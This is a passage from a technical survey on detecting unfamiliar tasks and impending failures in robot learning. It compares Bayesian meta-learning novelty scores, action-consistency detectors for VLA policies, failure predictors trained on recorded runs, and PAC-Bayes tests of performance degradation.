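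The distance term, on the left, is 7.5 for an average of 4 and 0.1 for an average of 0.5. The scatter term measures how much the observations disagree. If two observations were −4 and two were 4, the average and the distance term would both be 0, but the scatter term would be 128. A high score can therefore mean either that the task is new or that the observations do not fit any single task, and computing the terms separately shows which. The scatter term would also reveal the kind of conflict between cues that PETNet's combined variance does not show.

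The constant and the usual size of the scatter term both change with the number of observations, so an engineer needs a separate threshold for each observation count.

The calculation also assumes that the prior is known exactly, but in practice meta-training estimates it, and the estimate is poor when there are few training tasks. Suppose an engineer had estimated the mean and variance from the averages of ten training tasks and got the values above. After allowing for the error in those estimates, the engineer should expect about one familiar task in 200 to give an average as extreme as 4. With five training tasks, the figure would be about one in 40. The variety of the training tasks also matters. The pushing benchmark has hundreds of tasks, but they contain no information about how much tasks other than pushing can differ.

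### A distribution over functions

In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022) represent a task as a function from inputs to outputs and learn a distribution over such functions. They call their method LUMA; an earlier version of the paper called it UnLiMiTD.

Exact Bayesian inference is impossible for most neural networks because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. LUMA replaces the network with a linear model. It computes *J*(*x*), the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and uses them as features:

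$$y = J(x)\, w + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Each task has its own *w*. Because *w* is Gaussian and the model is linear, the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the tasks form a Gaussian process. For *K* observed outputs *Y*, the novelty score has an exact formula:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[(Y - J\mu)^\top S^{-1} (Y - J\mu) + \log\det S + K \log 2\pi\right], \qquad S = J\Sigma J^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

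The first part is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the observed outputs and those the prior predicts. Meta-training minimises the same score on the training tasks, so LUMA needs no separate detector. As in the Laplace approximation, the full covariance matrix would be too large for a big network, so LUMA lets *w* vary only in the few directions that affect the predictions most (ten in the main experiments).

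This score uses the measured outputs, unlike the Gaussian-process variance that Keller and colleagues computed from a policy's features. The score can therefore detect a new relation between familiar inputs and outputs.

Park and colleagues tested detection on synthetic curves. In one test, LUMA learned from sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, and had to flag straight lines and parabolas as new using a few noisy points from each curve. In another, it learned from sine waves and lines, so only parabolas were new. The table gives the AUROC with five points per curve.

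| Method | Trained on sine waves | Trained on sine waves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Conditional neural process | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Transformer neural process | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| BaMAML | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two neural processes use a network to summarise the points and predict the rest of the curve. PLATIPUS and BaMAML adapt several sampled sets of weights to the new task. Deep kernel transfer applies a Gaussian process to learned features. Park and colleagues suggest that it fails because it measures uncertainty about individual inputs rather than whole tasks.

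The researchers made these tests easier for LUMA by giving it the true noise level and, in the second test, the true number of clusters. Lines and parabolas also differ more obviously from sine waves than one manipulation task may differ from another.

LUMA needed fewer training tasks than the conditional neural process to predict well. After meta-training on only ten sine waves, its mean squared error with five points was 0.02, compared with 1.98 for the conditional neural process. With unlimited training tasks, the errors were 0.003 and 0.05 respectively. The researchers also used LUMA to predict an object's orientation from images. With five example images, its average error was 19 degrees, the lowest of the methods compared, but with ten it was 7.7 degrees, against 3.9 for deep kernel transfer. These results concern only prediction, and a model that predicts well on familiar tasks may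 still fail to detect new ones.

### Several clusters of familiar tasks

Detection becomes harder when the training tasks form separate clusters. Suppose half of the training tasks have *z* near −3 and half near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to all the tasks has mean 0 and variance 9.25. The next table compares its novelty score with that of a mixture of two Gaussians, one per cluster.

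| Task | Score under one Gaussian | Score under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| *z* = 3, in the middle of a cluster | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| *z* = 0, between the clusters | 2.0 | 18.2 |

The single Gaussian has the same weakness as the Mahalanobis distance. Both give the lower score to the task between the clusters, although it lies six standard deviations from either one. A robot that had learned to push and to lift could have the same problem with a demonstration that resembled neither skill.

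LUMA handles clusters with a mixture of Gaussian processes. If *s*ⱼ is the score under cluster *j* and there are α clusters, the combined score is

$$s = \log \alpha - \log \sum_{j=1}^{\alpha} e^{-s_j}$$

so a task needs to fit only one cluster to look familiar. The training tasks do not need cluster labels, but the engineer has to choose α, and the method assumes that all clusters are equally common. To make predictions, LUMA picks the cluster that fits the new data best and ignores the others. When Park and colleagues trained a single Gaussian process on both sine waves and lines, its mean fell between the two clusters and matched neither.

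### New inputs and priors of the wrong form

LUMA scores how probable the outputs are given the inputs, but not how usual the inputs are. Chen, Huang and colleagues criticise earlier Bayesian meta-learning methods for the same omission in *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models* (2023). A new task may follow the same relation as a training task but have very different inputs, and a model that scores only the outputs given the inputs can then be confidently wrong. They also argue that the usual Gaussian priors are too simple to match a real distribution of tasks.

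Their method, energy-based meta-learning (EBML), lets neural networks define the distributions. An energy function *E* gives a density through

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the total probability 1. Because *E* can be any network, the density can have any number of peaks. Training lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of examples that the model generates itself. EBML infers a task embedding φ from the new task's data and computes

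$$s = \sum_j E_{\text{data}}(x_j, y_j, \phi) + E_{\text{prior}}(\phi)$$

The data energy rises when an input–output pair fits the inferred task poorly, and the prior energy rises when the embedding lies far from those of the training tasks. These energies correspond roughly to the scatter and distance terms in the worked example. Their sum approximates the marginal likelihood, because it uses one value of φ instead of averaging over all values and omits the data energy's *Z*, which can differ between tasks.

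Chen and colleagues tested the score on sine waves with new amplitudes, phases or frequencies, and on molecules. In the molecule tasks, a model used 10 to 50 examples to predict how strongly molecules bind to a target, and the new tasks contained molecules from different size groups. The table gives the AUROCs of two scores for four earlier methods. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's predictions, and "misfit" is the negative log-likelihood of the example data after the model has adapted to them.

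| Method | Sine waves, spread | Sine waves, misfit | Molecules, spread | Molecules, misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABML | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| F-PACOH-GP | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| MetaFun | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

On the sine waves, spread was no better than chance for two methods and far worse than chance for a third. As in the worked example, these models were at least as certain about new tasks as about familiar ones. Misfit did better than spread for all four methods on the sine waves, but spread did better for three of the four on the molecules, where the inputs themselves were new. An engineer who chose between spread and misfit by testing them on one kind of shift could therefore end up with a detector that fails on another. EBML's energy sum reached 0.98 on the sine waves and more than 0.99 on the molecules.

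The form of the prior also mattered. With a threshold that caught 95% of the new sine waves, the data energy alone wrongly flagged 29% of familiar ones, and adding the prior energy cut this to 14%. Adding a Gaussian prior term to the conditional neural process lowered its false alarm rate only from 38% to 34%.

They also tested EBML on image classification, with tasks from unfamiliar collections such as traffic signs. It reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99 with two base models, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 for the best alternatives. None of their tests involved a robot.

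EBML can also adapt to a task it has flagged. It adjusts some of the model's parameters to move the task embedding back towards the familiar region while still fitting the data. This raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar image collections from 59.2% to 60.2%. On a robot, the same step could be dangerous, because a demonstration of a truly new task might end up with the embedding of an old one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some new tasks may be better learned without the prior.

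### Changes that passive data never reveal

A novelty score can detect a change only if it affects the robot's observations. For example, if a motor has lost half of its maximum force but the robot lifts only light blocks, its observations will be the same as with a healthy motor. Their likelihood will also be the same, so no score computed from them can detect the fault.

In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) have the robot run experiments on its environment. They describe an environment by its causal factors, such as the mass of a block or the health of a motor, and call a new environment out-of-task-distribution if a factor that stayed constant in training has changed. For example, if the block's mass varied in training but the motors always worked, a broken motor would count as out-of-task-distribution, but an unfamiliar mass would not.

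These cases can look alike at first. If the robot fails to lift a block, the block may be heavy or the motor may be weak. GalilAI separates them as follows. It infers an embedding of the new environment and collects the training environments with similar embeddings, in this case those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions *a* that splits all these environments, including the new one, into two clusters with clearly different outcomes:

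$$\max_a \left[\, d_{12}(a) - w_1(a) - w_2(a) \,\right]$$

Here *d*₁₂ is the smallest distance between outcomes in different clusters, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the largest distances within each cluster. If the block is heavy, the new environment behaves like the others and no action separates them well, but if the motor is weak, some action should make the new environment behave differently. GalilAI raises an alarm if the new environment ends up alone in its cluster.

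Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI only in simulation, on a three-fingered robot that handled blocks and on three walking or hopping robots. They ran each combination of conditions ten times. With the three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no false alarms and detected every change in how often the robot received observations, but it detected changes in motor damping or block mass only when they were fairly large. It often missed a 20% change in body mass on two of the walking or hopping robots. Gravity was the hardest factor to test, and GalilAI had limited success unless gravity differed substantially from normal.

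For comparison, the researchers trained ensembles of networks to predict the robot's movements in the old and new environments and measured how much the predictions differed. This approach detected fewer changes or raised many false alarms.

GalilAI found experiments that make physical sense. A robot tested gravity by letting itself fall, since the acceleration of a falling body does not depend on its mass. A robot tested its mass by standing on its head instead of moving along the ground, so that friction would not affect the result. Such experiments could damage a real robot, especially if a motor is already failing. The search also has to try many actions in both the new environment and the similar training environments, which is far easier in a simulator.

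### Adapting to new robot bodies

In *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Adaptation Across Robotic Platforms*, Ghadirzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated each robot body as a task, so a new robot was a new task. They created 400 simulated robots by changing the dimensions of four commercial arms: YuMi, Baxter, Franka Emika and Kinova.

The method infers a Gaussian distribution over two-dimensional embeddings from five demonstrated movements of a new robot. As in PEARL, a penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed prior. Another network turns each sampled embedding into starting weights for the part of the policy that generates movements, and a gradient step on the demonstrations then refines the weights. Sampling several embeddings gives several candidate policies, which is useful if five movements do not identify the robot's body precisely.

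The researchers tested the method on a real YuMi arm with grippers ranging from 1 centimetre shorter to 2 centimetres longer than the original. After meta-training on 100 simulated variants of YuMi and adaptation with five demonstrations, the arm picked up objects in 90.8% of attempts on average. These were small changes to a familiar robot body, so the result shows that the method can adapt but doesn't show that it can detect a new task.

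In simulation, the researchers also left one of the four platforms out of meta-training and then tried to adapt to it. Neither their method nor the three alternatives worked well. When they left out Baxter, the encoder placed the Baxter robots close to the YuMi robots it had trained on. A novelty score based only on the embedding would therefore probably have been low, even though adaptation worked poorly. This resembles feature collapse, but for whole tasks. Including 10 or 20 robots from the missing platform in meta-training reduced the errors considerably.

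Ghadirzadeh and colleagues did not test a novelty detector, but their results suggest that such a detector should also check how well the adapted model reproduces the demonstrated movements, as EBML does with its data energy.

### Exact inference with linear task models

You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, bring the exact marginal likelihood to robot control. Their method, GLiBRL, learns from rewards and represents a task by how the robot's state changes and what reward it receives. A neural network computes features of each state and action, and a linear model predicts the next state from them. Only the linear coefficients differ between tasks. If the rows of *C* are the features from each step and *Y* contains the next states, the coefficients have posterior mean

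$$M' = (\Xi + C^\top C)^{-1}(\Xi M + C^\top Y)$$

where *M* is the prior mean and Ξ is the prior precision relative to the noise. With one constant feature, *M* = 0 and Ξ = 0.25, four observations averaging 4 give *M*′ = 16/4.25 = 3.76, as in the worked example. A similar model predicts the reward.

This formula counts the prior once, however many steps the robot has taken. You and Kurniawati point out that in PEARL the correct factor for each step depends on the total number of steps, so the network has to learn a target that changes as the robot collects more data.

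GLiBRL also infers the amount of noise in each task, whereas LUMA treats it as known. Inferring the noise substantially reduced errors in predicting the next state in tests on simulated manipulation. Novelty detection also depends on a correct noise level. If the assumed variance in the worked example were four times too small, the scatter term would be four times too large, and familiar tasks could be flagged as novel.

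You and Kurniawati use the marginal likelihood to train the features but do not test whether it can detect unfamiliar tasks. Because the formula is exact, a detector could evaluate it with little computation. But the detector would treat the robot's states and actions as given, so it would have the gap that Chen and colleagues identified. The policy receives only the posterior means, so task uncertainty does not influence the robot's actions. When You and Kurniawati also gave the policy the covariances, training became very unstable.

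All their experiments were in simulation. They tested GLiBRL on two manipulation benchmarks, with 10 and 45 training tasks and five held-out tasks each. On both, You and Kurniawati report a higher overall success rate for GLiBRL than for any of the other methods. But MAML, the general meta-learning method behind MIL, had a slightly better average rank across the individual tasks on the smaller benchmark.

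The robot completed some of these held-out tasks without having trained on any of them. An alarm based on novelty alone could have stopped those successful attempts. Only tests on observed costs can show whether a new task makes the policy perform worse.

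## Monitoring actions and task progress during execution

Once a robot starts to move, a detector can also use the policy's proposed actions and their effect on the task. This evidence can help distinguish a robot that is failing from one that is only in an unfamiliar scene.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, found that novelty scores can raise many false alarms. In their simulation, a diffusion policy controlled two mobile robots that had to close a box. When the researchers changed the size and proportions of the objects, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. Three detectors that compared image features with those of earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. A detector that measured the consistency of the policy's actions caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of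 the successful runs.

### The entropy of sampled action chunks

If a policy's training covers a situation well, each action chunk it generates should follow one of a few workable plans. Römer and colleagues use this idea in FIPER, a detector that combines random network distillation (RND) with an action score. At each observation *o*, FIPER samples *B* action chunks of *H* actions each and computes

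$$s(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \hat{E}\left(a_i^{(1)}, \ldots, a_i^{(B)}\right)$$

where *a*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the *i*-th action in the *j*-th chunk. *Ê* estimates the entropy of the samples by sorting them into bins, and the researchers apply it to the predicted positions of the robot's hand.

Entropy suits this purpose better than variance. Suppose the bins are 1 centimetre wide. If half of the samples go 10 centimetres to the left and half go 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 cm² but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, the variance is about 5 cm² but the entropy is 3 bits. The policy has two clear plans in the first case and none in the second, and only entropy is higher in the second case.

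FIPER treats each step of the chunk separately because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples. The score therefore doesn't reflect how the steps fit together. Chunks that jump between the left and right routes at every step would get the same score as chunks that follow one route throughout.

FIPER sums the action score and the RND score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It needs no recorded failures. On the three simulated and two real tasks described earlier, its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone and 67% for RND alone. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. For every method, Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across these same tasks, so the figures are probably optimistic.

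Requiring both scores to agree prevents many false alarms. With the same type of threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either score could raise an alarm, the detector caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

### Agreement between successive plans

Robots usually execute only the first *k* actions in a chunk of *h*, so the last *h* − *k* actions overlap in time with the next chunk. A policy that keeps changing its predictions for the overlapping time steps is behaving erratically.

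Agia and colleagues measure these changes with a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). At each prediction, STAC samples a batch of chunks and compares the distribution of the overlapping actions with the previous one. The score after *j* comparisons is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

where π̄ is the earlier distribution of the overlapping actions, π̃ is the later one, and *D̂* is a statistical distance between them. One option for *D̂* is the maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether samples from the two batches resemble each other as much as samples within each batch do.

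STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90% on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, which allows several routes. On the box-closing task, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 94% for a score based on the diffusion policy's training loss. Comparing whole distributions, as STAC does, therefore seems to help most when a task has several good solutions.

Adding up the distances lets STAC detect slight jitter that lasts for a whole run. But the sum also grows with time, and failed runs tend to last longer. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores detected failures mainly by their length and raised alarms late. In their comparison, STAC's balanced accuracy averaged 68%, and its correct alarms came after 42% of the maximum episode length, compared with 30% for FIPER.

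Comparing distributions can also mislead. Suppose a policy first gives the left and right routes equal probability and then settles on the left. The distributions differ, so STAC rises even though nothing is wrong. If every new chunk is equally likely to go left or right, the distributions are identical and STAC stays near zero, even if the robot keeps switching sides.

Action chunk consistency (ACC), the second part of VLA-FAIL, compares only the chunk that the robot was following with the one that replaces it. Seligmann and colleagues define the score as

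$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{D(H-R)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \left| a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d} \right|$$

Here *H* is the length of a chunk, *R* is the number of actions that the robot executes from it, and *D* = 3 for the three coordinates of the robot's hand. The divisor *v*_d is the range of positions that the new chunk covers along coordinate *d* during the overlap, so it reflects the robot's speed. A mismatch of 1 centimetre counts as 0.1 if the hand is due to travel 10 centimetres, but as 0.5 if it is due to travel only 2. A minimum value for *v*_d keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the robot is almost still.

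A single change of plan is normal, so the detector smooths the score:

$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat{s}_t$$

If the raw score jumps to a higher level and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven new chunks to cover half of the rise. Smoothing prevents false alarms but delays correct ones. ACC needs no extra action samples, so it takes much less computation than STAC or entropy.

### Smooth, confident and wrong

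A robot may place an object in the wrong spot with one steady movement, or stop. Its actions are then consistent and their entropy may be low, so neither kind of action score gives a warning. In tests that mainly produced such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model in a detector called Sentinel to catch the failures STAC misses. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the attempt so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes out an analysis of the robot's progress, then classifies the attempt as normal or failing. The model catches confident mistakes because it compares the scene with the goal, whereas STAC compares the policy's outputs only with one another.

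GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, needed video to tell failed runs of the box-closing task from successful ones. When it received a single image, it classified every run as failing. With video, it caught 77% of the failures and raised no alarm in 91% of the successful runs. It missed some erratic failures that were harder to see, which STAC caught.

Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does. In the tests where STAC caught 44% of failures, Sentinel caught 93%, and its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. In 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, 10 of which failed, STAC caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and Sentinel caught all ten with one false alarm.

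GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable if the robot has stalled but is too slow if it is about to knock something over. A vision-language model can also miss a wrong movement before its result is visible. In the RC-NF tests described earlier, GPT-5 did no better than chance at detecting that the arm was heading for the wrong compartment.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

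An alarm in the last second of a failed run is of little use, but ordinary measures of accuracy count it as fully correct. The penalised detection time (PDT) of Seligmann and colleagues, used earlier to compare distance scores, corrects for this. If a detector raises alarms at 0.2 and 0.5 of the way through two failed runs and misses a third failure, which counts as 1, the average PDT is 0.57. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but more false ones. To cover this trade-off, the researchers compute the precision *P* and average PDT at every threshold. They discard any threshold that another beats on one measure without being worse on the other, and sort the rest by precision. The area under the resulting curve is

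$$\text{AUCPDT} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} (P_k - P_{k-1})\, \text{PDT}_k$$

Lower AUCPDT values are better. The area starts at the precision of a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run. That precision equals the share of runs that fail, so the worst possible AUCPDT is 1 minus the failure rate. If 80% of runs fail, even a useless detector scores 0.2, so values are comparable only between detectors tested on the same runs.

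Seligmann and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUCPR), which ignores timing. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the failure rate.

### VLA-FAIL on real robots and in simulation

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either ACC or the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD) exceeds its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, in six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. Blocks and Stack T required precision, Kitchen and Drawer had many stages, the Cups demonstrations included several valid solutions, and Mixer depended on the written instruction. They replayed the recorded runs to compute STAC and entropy, because sampling 32 action chunks at each step was too slow for live use. The table gives the AUCPDT for π0.5.

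| Task | Entropy | STAC | ACC | LLMD | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Drawer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Stack T | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

ACC worked well on tasks such as Blocks and Kitchen, where the robot made fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. LLMD tended to catch more failures when the policy repeated an unsuccessful attempt or fell back on movements that did not fit the scene. VLA-FAIL, which combines the two, was never the worst choice, but it wasn't clearly better on average. Across the six tasks with π0.5, VLA-FAIL and ACC alone both averaged 0.31. With X-VLA, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.19 and LLMD alone 0.20.

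The researchers then used LIBERO-Plus, a large simulation benchmark that varies the LIBERO tasks in many ways. The table gives averages over its four groups of tasks.

| Score | X-VLA, AUCPR | X-VLA, AUCPDT | π0.5, AUCPR | π0.5, AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
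| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

No score was best in every comparison. STAC separated X-VLA's failures from its successes almost perfectly, but its alarms came late, and it was the worst of these scores for π0.5. It also did poorly on real robots, where its AUCPR averaged 0.48 across the six tasks. ACC alone had a higher AUCPR than VLA-FAIL for both policies, so adding LLMD made alarms for X-VLA earlier but less accurate. A score that works well for one policy in published results may perform very differently on another.

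These summary measures cover all thresholds, but a robot has to use one. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs per task, VLA-FAIL caught every failure of X-VLA on Kitchen but only 33% of π0.5's failures on Mixer. A single unusual run among the 20 can raise a threshold so much that the detector misses many failures.

VLA-FAIL's main advantage is its low overhead. It adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction, an increase of only 2.2% for X-VLA and 1.3% for π0.5. It requires no recorded failures, only the fine-tuning data that LLMD uses. ACC needs successive chunks to overlap, so it does not work if the robot carries out each chunk to the end. LLMD and ACC can both miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and actions may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does.

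### Learning from recorded failures

All the detectors so far in this section use only successful runs or demonstrations. If an engineer also has recordings of failures, a network can learn to recognise them directly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs to output a single number, the likelihood of failure. *SAFE* found that these features contain signs of success and failure that are similar across tasks, so it tested the detector on tasks absent from the training data. In tests with three VLAs, including π0 and OpenVLA (an open model with 7 billion parameters), it reports the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods compared.

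Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also learn from successes and failures, but predict what a proposed action will do before the robot carries it out. They first train a detector on camera images. Every image from a successful run gets a target risk of 0. In a failed run of *T* steps, the target at step *t* is

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

The target risk rises from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. The labels are crude, though, because the image halfway through the run gets a risk of 0.5 even if the robot made its only mistake in the last second.

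A second network uses the detector's features for the current image, together with the proposed action chunk, to predict the features after the robot has acted. The trained detector then converts this prediction into a future risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk is too high.

Liu and colleagues compared detectors using a time-weighted accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{i \in \text{detected}} \left(1 - \frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{success}}}\right)$$

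where *t*ᵢ is the time of the first alarm in a failed run of length *T*ᵢ, and *N*_quiet is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The table gives the results in simulation, with the better of two versions of SAFE. RoboTwin is a benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Policy and benchmark | STAC | FIPER | RND | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
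| OpenVLA, LIBERO | – | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.490 | 0.683 | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.507 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.589 | 0.701 |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.651 |

ReAP did best in all four settings, but training on failures did not guarantee an advantage. SAFE, which used failure data, was barely better for π0 and clearly worse for π0.5 than RND, which learned only from successes. STAC was no better than a detector that never raises an alarm.

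ReAP's predictions depend partly on the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues gave the prediction network an action chunk from another run of the same task instead of the proposed one, ReAP's score for OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. The choice of visual features also matters. A simple version of the image detector, which averaged the features of a general-purpose image network, scored 0.635, higher than SAFE.

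On a real robot controlled by π0.5, ReAP scored highest for stacking plates and picking up cubes. SAFE scored higher than ReAP for folding cloth, with 0.624 against 0.603. Producing a chunk of actions took 67 milliseconds without a detector and about 224 with STAC or FIPER. ReAP's prediction network added 14 milliseconds, and its image detector took 10.

The main drawback of this approach is that collecting failures takes time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. The recorded failures must also be representative of those the robot will have later. Liu and colleagues collected successes and failures for each of their real tasks.

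### Recognising the phase of a task

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labelled runs needed by first training a network on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The network learns to predict the features of future camera images from the current images and the robot's commands. The researchers then fine-tune it on runs that people have labelled with the task phase (such as picking or placing), any failure, and completion. The finished monitor needs only the instruction and recent camera images, so it works with any controller.

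Using 52 labelled runs across four tasks, RoboMonitor identified the correct phase 93.1% of the time. Recognising failures was much harder, and its average precision for them, which summarises the precision–recall curve, was 45.9%. Robometer, a model already trained to judge progress from successful and failed robot runs, reached 59.4% after fine-tuning on the same labels. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor improved to 72.0% and Robometer to 67.7%. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google DeepMind model from July 2026, reached 32.5% with a few labelled examples and no fine-tuning.

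Ajith and colleagues also connected RoboMonitor to a system that could start a prepared recovery movement. In 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12. It triggered no false recoveries in either test. Each assessment took about 0.2 seconds, fast enough to detect some failures that would be over before GPT-4o responded.

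### Early warnings inside OpenVLA

A network's internal features may indicate an approaching failure before the actions look unusual. Mahato and Ren (2026) tested this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* by running OpenVLA on five simulated LIBERO tasks, 20 times each. A black rectangle over part of the camera image reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

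Within failed runs, the classifier separated the last 15 steps before the failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The variance of OpenVLA's actions under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same classifier had an AUROC of only 0.689.

Even the high figure does not show that the classifier can predict failures in new runs, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The classifier may have learned to recognise particular situations. The failure times are also approximate, because a simple program labelled events such as a dropped object or stalled progress, and nobody checked the labels.

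The classifier also gave too many warnings for practical use. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images, and the classifier still issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. But a run contains many steps, so even a small false-alarm rate per step can interrupt almost every run.

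## Testing whether a new environment worsens performance

The test by Farid and colleagues, which the first section introduced with mugs and bowls, measures a robot's performance in the new environment directly instead of inferring it from unfamiliar features or erratic actions. The robot attempts its task several times there, and the test compares the results with an upper bound on the policy's expected cost in training conditions.

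Every attempt has a cost between 0 and 1. In the grasping task, a success costs 0 and a failure costs 1, so the expected cost is the failure rate. *c*_train is the policy's expected cost in environments from the training distribution, and *c*_new is its expected cost in the new ones. Under the researchers' narrow definition, the new environments are OOD only if *c*_new > *c*_train. Otherwise they count as within distribution, however different they look.

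### An upper bound on the training cost

The average cost over the training environments is usually too optimistic, because training chose the policy to do well in exactly those environments. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper bound that allows for this. The engineer first chooses a prior *P*₀, a distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training turns it into another distribution, *P*, and the engineer draws one policy from *P* and keeps it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

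$$c_{\text{train}} \le \hat{c}_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left[D_2(P \,\|\, P_0) + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \ln\left(2\sqrt{m}\right)\right]}$$

Here *ĉ*_train is the policy's average cost in the *m* training environments. *D*₂ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior and is zero if the two are the same. The first logarithm grows slowly as δ shrinks, so requiring more confidence widens the margin. The second grows slowly with *m*, but dividing by 2*m* still makes the margin smaller as *m* increases.

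In the mug experiment, the network's weights were fixed and the distribution covered only ten extra numbers that the network received with each depth map. The prior gave each number a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving one of these means by one standard deviation adds 1 to *D*₂, while the two logarithmic terms total 19.7 for 500 mugs and δ = 0.01. Training minimised the whole right-hand side, so it changed the distribution only where this lowered the cost by more than it widened the margin.

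With 500 mugs, the margin is at least 0.14 even if *D*₂ is zero. The paper gives the bound as 0.1, which is either rounded or comes from a tighter inequality in the proof. For the drone policy described below, trained on 10,000 environments, the margin is at least 0.03.

Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average cost of all the policies in *P*. To test such a bound, the robot would have to try many policies from *P* in the new environment, but a deployed robot normally runs only one. Farid and colleagues therefore use a version that holds for the single policy they drew. This version is somewhat looser, because its logarithmic terms add up to more than the 8.4 they would total in the ordinary version.

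The method is Bayesian only in a limited sense. It has a prior and a posterior, but the posterior does not have to follow Bayes' rule. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, whereas a wrong prior over tasks can make a novelty score misleading. The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the researchers trained the drone's prior on a separate set of 10,000 environments.

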